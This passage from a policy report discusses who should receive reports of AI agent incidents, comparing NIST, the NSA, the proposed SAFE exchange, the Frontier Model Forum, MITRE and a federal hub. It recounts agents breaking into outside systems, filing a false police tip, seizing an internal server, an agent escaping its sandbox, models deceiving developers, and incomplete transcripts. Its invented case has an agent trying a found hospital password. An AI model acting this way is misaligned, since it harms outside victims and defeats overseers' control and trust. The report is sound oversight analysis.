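Like NASA, NIST can't fine the people who report to it. Its staff also have relevant experience, because CAISI runs secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, and an official there or on the task force could ask for the reports. Before pilots sent any reports, NASA and the FAA agreed on what each agency would receive. CAISI would need a similar agreement, and it would still have to persuade somebody else to act on what it learned.

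The NSA is the better place for a transcript that contains a working attack. It has secure facilities and specialists who understand intrusions, and it could compare an agent's methods with those of foreign hackers. But material stored there could still leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

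The NSA's intelligence mission is a more lasting problem. Its cybersecurity staff would want a newly found software flaw repaired, while its intelligence staff might prefer to exploit it against a foreign target. A developer's report could reveal such a flaw to the NSA before the software's maker knew of it. European customers may also not want an American intelligence agency to receive their conversations in an incident log. Written limits on how the NSA could use the reports would reduce these concerns, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a secretive agency was following those limits.

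Sending every report to both centres exposes developers to the drawbacks of reporting to the NSA, even when nothing in a report needs the NSA's protection. The Philadelphia tip, for example, involved a public web form, and NIST could study it alone. The government could send the NSA only reports of working attacks, stolen weights or suspected foreign involvement, and let CAISSI hold the rest.

### Supporters, critics and victims

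Hoefer supports the practices because a collection of reports could show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming events in tests seldom lead to harm. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common reporting formats and coordinated information sharing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, according to the National Law Review. If so, developers might adopt these voluntary practices to protect themselves in court. This would give them an incentive to keep better logs, but not necessarily to send more candid reports.

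The main complaint about victims comes from a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, in the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* By his count, about half of some 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October involved an outside party. None of these parties was training or testing an agent at the time, but the practices mainly address organisations that do. He also warns that companies typically keep access logs for 90 days, so a victim may have deleted its evidence before anyone tells it about an incident. Based on the known dates, 90-day retention would have left Philadelphia's police nine days to save their logs and the Australian government six.

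He sells help with this kind of problem, but the arithmetic is correct. The agencies do ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Those terms are better than most victims got in 2026. But victims still depend on the developer to notice the incident and follow voluntary advice.

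The practices also call for developers to create channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents. These channels are little use to a victim that, like Hugging Face, does not know whose agents attacked it. The victim could report to CISA, which compares incidents and warns other potential targets. But if the developer volunteered an account of what its agents had done, that account would go to NIST and the NSA. No agency would have both the victim's logs and the developer's explanation unless the three agencies pooled their reports or the law also required the developer to notify CISA.

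## Proposals for a shared holder of AI incident reports

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, each company held part of the evidence, and they took days to put it together. An exchange that received reports from both might have matched them sooner. On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip maker Nvidia had launched a week earlier, proposed one called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. Hugging Face was the victim of the July breach, and CrowdStrike had helped OpenAI's lawyers investigate it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft for public comment.

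Existing channels for reporting flaws in AI systems work poorly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* finds that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't help others learn of it sooner. Channels for ordinary software flaws don't fit well either. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it should never have reached, there is no patch to issue. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because the news never covers an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

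### What members would report

Under the draft, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any event in which an AI system does one of these things:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Companies would also report certain near misses. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an attack even if it had believed the target was a simulation. That rule would have mattered in 2026, when several break-ins began as misconfigured tests.

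The list clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations, and the non-public files that an OpenAI agent opened on Australia's Medicare portal. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify, because the agent used a web form open to any visitor. The message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May was inside the company, so it would count only as a near miss, if at all. A model that deceives its developer without touching anyone else's system, which California's law can cover, does not obviously fit any of the three categories. The list reflects the background of SAFE's drafters, who work mostly in security.

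The rule on probing takes effect only when the operator becomes suspicious, so a company that monitored its agents poorly would have fewer events to report than one that watched them closely.

The deadlines below combine accounts from Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, an unsigned article from TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents.

| Deadline | What the member does |
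|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its preliminary facts on 19 August. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. A cooperative company can therefore roughly keep to this timetable, at least when the victim has already gone public.

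The duty to notify victims would have made more difference to the Australian government, which heard about the Medicare files a month after OpenAI discovered what had happened.

Publication is the weakest of these duties. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Most companies with a serious incident will soon face a subpoena or a lawsuit, and they could cite those constraints to delay publication for a long time.

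### Where the evidence would be

Members would preserve prompts, traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), tool calls, and the identities, permissions and passwords involved. TinyFish adds records of human interventions. Records like these would be enough to answer most of the questions METR asked at OpenAI.

It is unclear whether the drafters intend members to hand evidence over or only preserve it. SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance would analyse what it receives, and Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he wants cybersecurity experts to have access to agents' records after an accident. But neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the reports by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive explain whether members would send SAFE the traces or only a description, where SAFE would store them, or whose staff could read them. TinyFish lists an independent holder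 of the data among the things SAFE lacks.

If members kept the traces and sent only a report, SAFE would depend on each company's own account. The first transcripts OpenAI gave METR left out most of the relevant activity, and nobody reading a four-day report could have known what was missing. If members sent everything, SAFE would hold working attacks and possibly passwords still in use from many companies. Someone would also have to employ SAFE's analysts. If they came from member companies, a cloud provider's engineer might read a competitor's security logs.

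The drafters could easily add a compromise in which a member keeps its own logs but sends SAFE a cryptographic hash of them, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. An investigator who obtained the logs six months later could recompute the hash to check that nobody had edited them since. This would not show that the logs were complete or accurate when the company made the hash. It would have helped with the OpenAI message board only if the company had sent the hash before agents gained control of the server.

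### The comparison with NASA

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system, as an example to learn from, and Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on it. Both get the example partly wrong. ASRS exists for events that did not become accidents, but the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents.

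Boitano compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and records what it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is good, but ASRS uses people's accounts rather than recordings, so the agreements that cover airlines' recordings in ASIAS would be a closer model for SAFE. Those agreements also settle the questions of storage and access that the public descriptions of SAFE leave open.

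SAFE also treats reporters differently from ASRS. Pilots report to ASRS as individuals, and NASA does not keep their names. A SAFE member would report as a company, tell the victim what its agent had done, and keep detailed evidence against itself. The regulator promises pilots some immunity in return for reporting, but SAFE members would get none. Governments could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers", which would not commit them to offering immunity. According to the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights."

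Nvidia doesn't think this will keep companies away. Julien Soriano, a deputy head of security there, told Axios that "there's been very little pushback", and the alliance expects companies to share because security teams already exchange information about threats. But most of that information concerns what criminals have done to the company sharing it, while a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else. A security chief who is happy to sign a report about an attack may need a lawyer's permission to sign a SAFE report. The pushback so far has also come from people commenting on a draft, none of whom has had to file anything.

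TinyFish's claim that SAFE has no legal safe harbour "of any kind" is slightly too strong. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, if it is still in force, also protects companies that share threat indicators with one another. The Act would cover the method an agent used to get into a server, but probably not the staff decisions behind the incident.

Members could also protect one another by contract. Railways that join the close-call system agree not to discipline workers who report, and SAFE's members could likewise agree not to use each other's reports in court. The alliance has more than 120 organisations, including cloud and security companies, so such a clause would bind a fair number of likely victims, but not a hospital, a police department or a prosecutor. Only a legislature could give SAFE reports a privilege like the one hospitals have.

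The draft is better than ASRS in some respects. Under ASRS, nobody tells the other people involved in a pilot's near miss, nobody preserves the evidence, and any repair depends on whoever receives NASA's alert. SAFE would address all three problems, at least as written.

### Is it neutral?

The Linux Foundation recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings. It also recommends a governing body drawn from across the AI ecosystem and the same process for open and proprietary systems. Nvidia gave up formal control of the alliance on 2 September by moving all of it to the foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company had largely directed the group, and thinks the move should make others more willing to contribute. The foundation has long hosted projects on which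 competitors work together.

A day later, according to TNW, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. The purchase would put two of SAFE's five lead drafters under one owner. Hugging Face also hosts models and data for much of the industry and is likely to be attacked again. After the purchase, a developer whose agent attacked it would be reporting the attack to a subsidiary of the developer's main chip supplier.

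The drafters' products create a more ordinary conflict of interest. SAFE would publish recommended controls, detection rules and reference configurations, and its drafters make tools that apply them. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published on the same day as the draft, devotes most of its length to such tools. They include OpenShell, an Nvidia program that restricts what an agent can see and do, and a Cisco product that runs on top of it. If SAFE found that agents kept escaping through badly restricted software, it might recommend a fix that closely resembles OpenShell. That might also be the right fix, since people who build these tools understand the problem, and many of the tools are open for anyone to inspect. SAFE could reduce the conflict by publishing tests that any company's product can pass, which the Linux Foundation mentions as one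 possible output.

The alliance also takes a side in the commercial argument between open and closed models. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes open models as "foundational to secure AI". OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and their lawyers might reasonably wonder whether an exchange hosted by the alliance would report a closed model's failure fairly. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that neither company had joined by early September, although Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the known agent break-ins of 2026, so without them SAFE would learn about such events mainly from the victims.

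Victims' reports are still worth having. The draft invites cloud providers, toolmakers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, as well as developers. A reader's comment on Gabriel Accascina's CircleID article gives an example from Alibaba, where a cloud firewall detected an experimental agent called ROME breaking out. The training team first took it for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall log's timestamps with the record of the training run. When the firewall and the agent belong to different companies, someone has to bring the two logs together, and SAFE could do that.

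### Accascina's objection

Accascina, the pilot who compared SAFE with ASRS, supports an exchange but thinks the draft lacks a public institution like NASA, which runs ASRS, has no enforcement power and sells nothing to airlines. He wants bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already tracks AI incidents, to help decide how SAFE classifies incidents and who receives its lessons. He does not want governments to run the exchange or read confidential reports.

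He worries about timing because the categories chosen in a pilot phase tend to last. He cites ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet domain names. The US government started the process that created it in 1998, and by his account its international legitimacy didn't match its power until 2016. A similar delay could do more harm with incident reports, because domain names worked throughout those years, while incident categories shape what people record. If SAFE's form had no place for an agent that deceives its developer, nobody could count those cases later.

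Accascina proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and lessons become public. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company involved could correct errors but could not alone decide whether publication was safe. This would clearly improve on a 30-day report that the company can postpone for legal reasons. It would also take account of the many developers outside any membership list, since anyone with enough computing power can run an open model and repeat a mistake that members already understand.

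In early September SAFE was still a proposal. The alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments, and Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes it as an active project.

### Two exchanges that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum covers the developers that SAFE is missing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. Slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop list what the Forum exchanges:

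- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that someone can exploit in a frontier model, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data
- threats, such as a method for stealing or manipulating a model
- capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking or help with chemical and biological weapons.

The list does not include incidents themselves, though an incident could produce any of the items on it. A developer could tell the others about a new jailbreak without mentioning whom it had harmed. The Forum also plays no part in mandatory reporting, and according to the slides, governments should avoid designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a duty to report. If telling a competitor about a flaw started a 72-hour reporting deadline, developers would tell competitors less. But separating information sharing from mandatory reporting also lets six large companies know about a danger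 before any regulator does.

MITRE, the non-profit that holds airlines' data for ASIAS, opened its AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024. Anyone can submit a report through a website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a group of trusted contributors, which organisations that submit reports can apply to join. More than 15 companies worked on the wider project, including CrowdStrike, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. The service grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it suits cases in which a person attacked a model better than cases in which an AI agent attacked someone on its own initiative.

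| | SAFE (draft) | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members, which could include developers, cloud providers, researchers and infrastructure operators | Large AI developers | Anyone can submit; accepted contributors receive data |
| Material | Agent incidents, some near misses, repairs | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them |
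| De-identification | In published findings, according to TinyFish | Unclear | Before MITRE shares a report |
| Known use | None; still a proposal | Agreement signed; use unclear | Service open; use hard to judge from outside |

The last row is the weak point of all three. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how the Forum's members use their agreement. ATLAS includes public case studies, but readers can't tell whether a given one came from a confidential report. NASA, by contrast, publishes how many reports it receives each month and how many alerts it sends. The Forum and MITRE could publish the same two figures without naming anyone, which would at least show outsiders how active the exchanges are.

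### A federal hub or an international registry

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, want a federal hub for AI incident reports. Unlike a private exchange, a federal law could require OpenAI and Anthropic to take part, protect their reports from courts and regulators, and fund staff who don't work for a member company. But it could equally create another office like New York's, which will both receive the reports and enforce the law.

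Wei and Heim's paper in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference on AI offers a useful checklist for such a proposal. It breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The word "hub" covers only part of one choice, the recipient. SAFE's draft covers more, including which events count and what members must do afterwards, but is weakest on who would receive the evidence.

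Their definition of an incident includes every event that could have caused harm but did not, though they acknowledge that a working system would need something more precise. A compulsory hub using their wording could receive a report each time an agent tried to access something it was blocked from. They also list several uses for incident data that need different records, such as preventing a repeat, discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. An engineer preventing a repeat needs one detailed trace, while an insurer needs a count of incidents and some measure of how much the agents were used.

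In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international registry. Incidents already cross borders. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and opened files in an Australian government portal, and officials in each country learned about their own case separately. An international body could see that the cases were related.

Since the early 1980s, countries have exchanged reports on events at nuclear power plants through a similar system, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, with access restricted to participants. Each country decides which events to send, so the system receives little from a government that does not want to report. An international AI registry would probably have the same problem. No government is likely to send a rival a transcript containing a working cyberattack, so the registry would have to work from summaries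 that others had prepared. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor avoids this dependence by collecting incidents from news reports, but it misses those the press did not cover.

### One near miss by three routes

An invented case shows how the routes differ. On Monday 1 March 2027, a developer is testing an agent on an internal network. The agent discovers that a server meant only for downloading approved software also passes requests to the open internet. It finds an old log containing a password for the database of a hospital that uses the developer's models. It tries the password, but the cloud company hosting the database refuses the login because the password has expired. That afternoon an engineer at the developer notices the attempt and stops the test.

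Nobody was hurt, but other developers use the same server software and may have the same security hole in their networks. The hospital would want to know that its password was in somebody's log. The cloud company has a record of one failed login and no reason to connect it with AI.

We assume that the developer belongs to SAFE and to the Forum, that SAFE has adopted its draft, and that this event counts as a reportable near miss. For the federal hub, we also assume a law that Congress has not written. It would require near misses to be reported within 72 hours, keep the reports from enforcers, make the developer notify anyone whose system an agent tried to enter, and give the hub two weeks to send out a de-identified warning.

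| Who learns | Through SAFE | Through the Forum | Through a federal hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and cloud company | As soon as possible, if they count as "affected" | Nothing | Promptly, from the developer |
| Custodian | Initial report by 5 March | Whatever the developer shares | Full report by 4 March |
| Other large developers | Public facts by 31 March, "when appropriate"; SAFE's guidance later | The method, whenever the developer shares it | Warning without the developer's name by 18 March |
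| Smaller developers | The same as large ones | Nothing | The same warning |
| Maker of the server software | The same as developers, unless someone tells it sooner | Nothing, unless the developer tells it separately | The same warning |
| Regulators | Whatever becomes public | Nothing | The warning only |
| Public | Preliminary facts by 31 March, "when appropriate" | Nothing | Yearly totals |

The Forum could be the quickest way to warn other large developers, since an engineer could describe the hole to about five counterparts the same day. But it might fail completely, because the hole is in ordinary server software rather than a model and so does not clearly fit any of the Forum's three categories. Smaller developers would have to find the hole themselves.

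SAFE would make the most information public, perhaps including the developer's name, so the developer's lawyers would scrutinize the word "affected". They could argue that the attempt affected nobody because the database refused the login, and that the hospital therefore needs no notice. The drafters could close this gap by requiring notice to anyone whose system or password an agent tried to use.

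The hub does well in the table partly because it relies on a hypothetical law. If reporting were voluntary, as it is now under the practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA, every entry in the hub's column might be "nothing". A warning without the developer's name might not stay anonymous, because the hospital and the cloud company would already know whose agent it was and could tell others.

If the developer had never joined SAFE, the exchange could receive a report only from the cloud company, which sees failed logins all day and would not report one. The compulsory hub should still receive a report, but a developer that preferred to stay quiet would run little risk, because no outsider would know that anything had happened. The hub could detect the missing report only if it had a second record to compare, as the offshore statistical office did. It would need a routine log of the developer's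 tests, the cloud company's list of failed logins, and someone with permission to read both.
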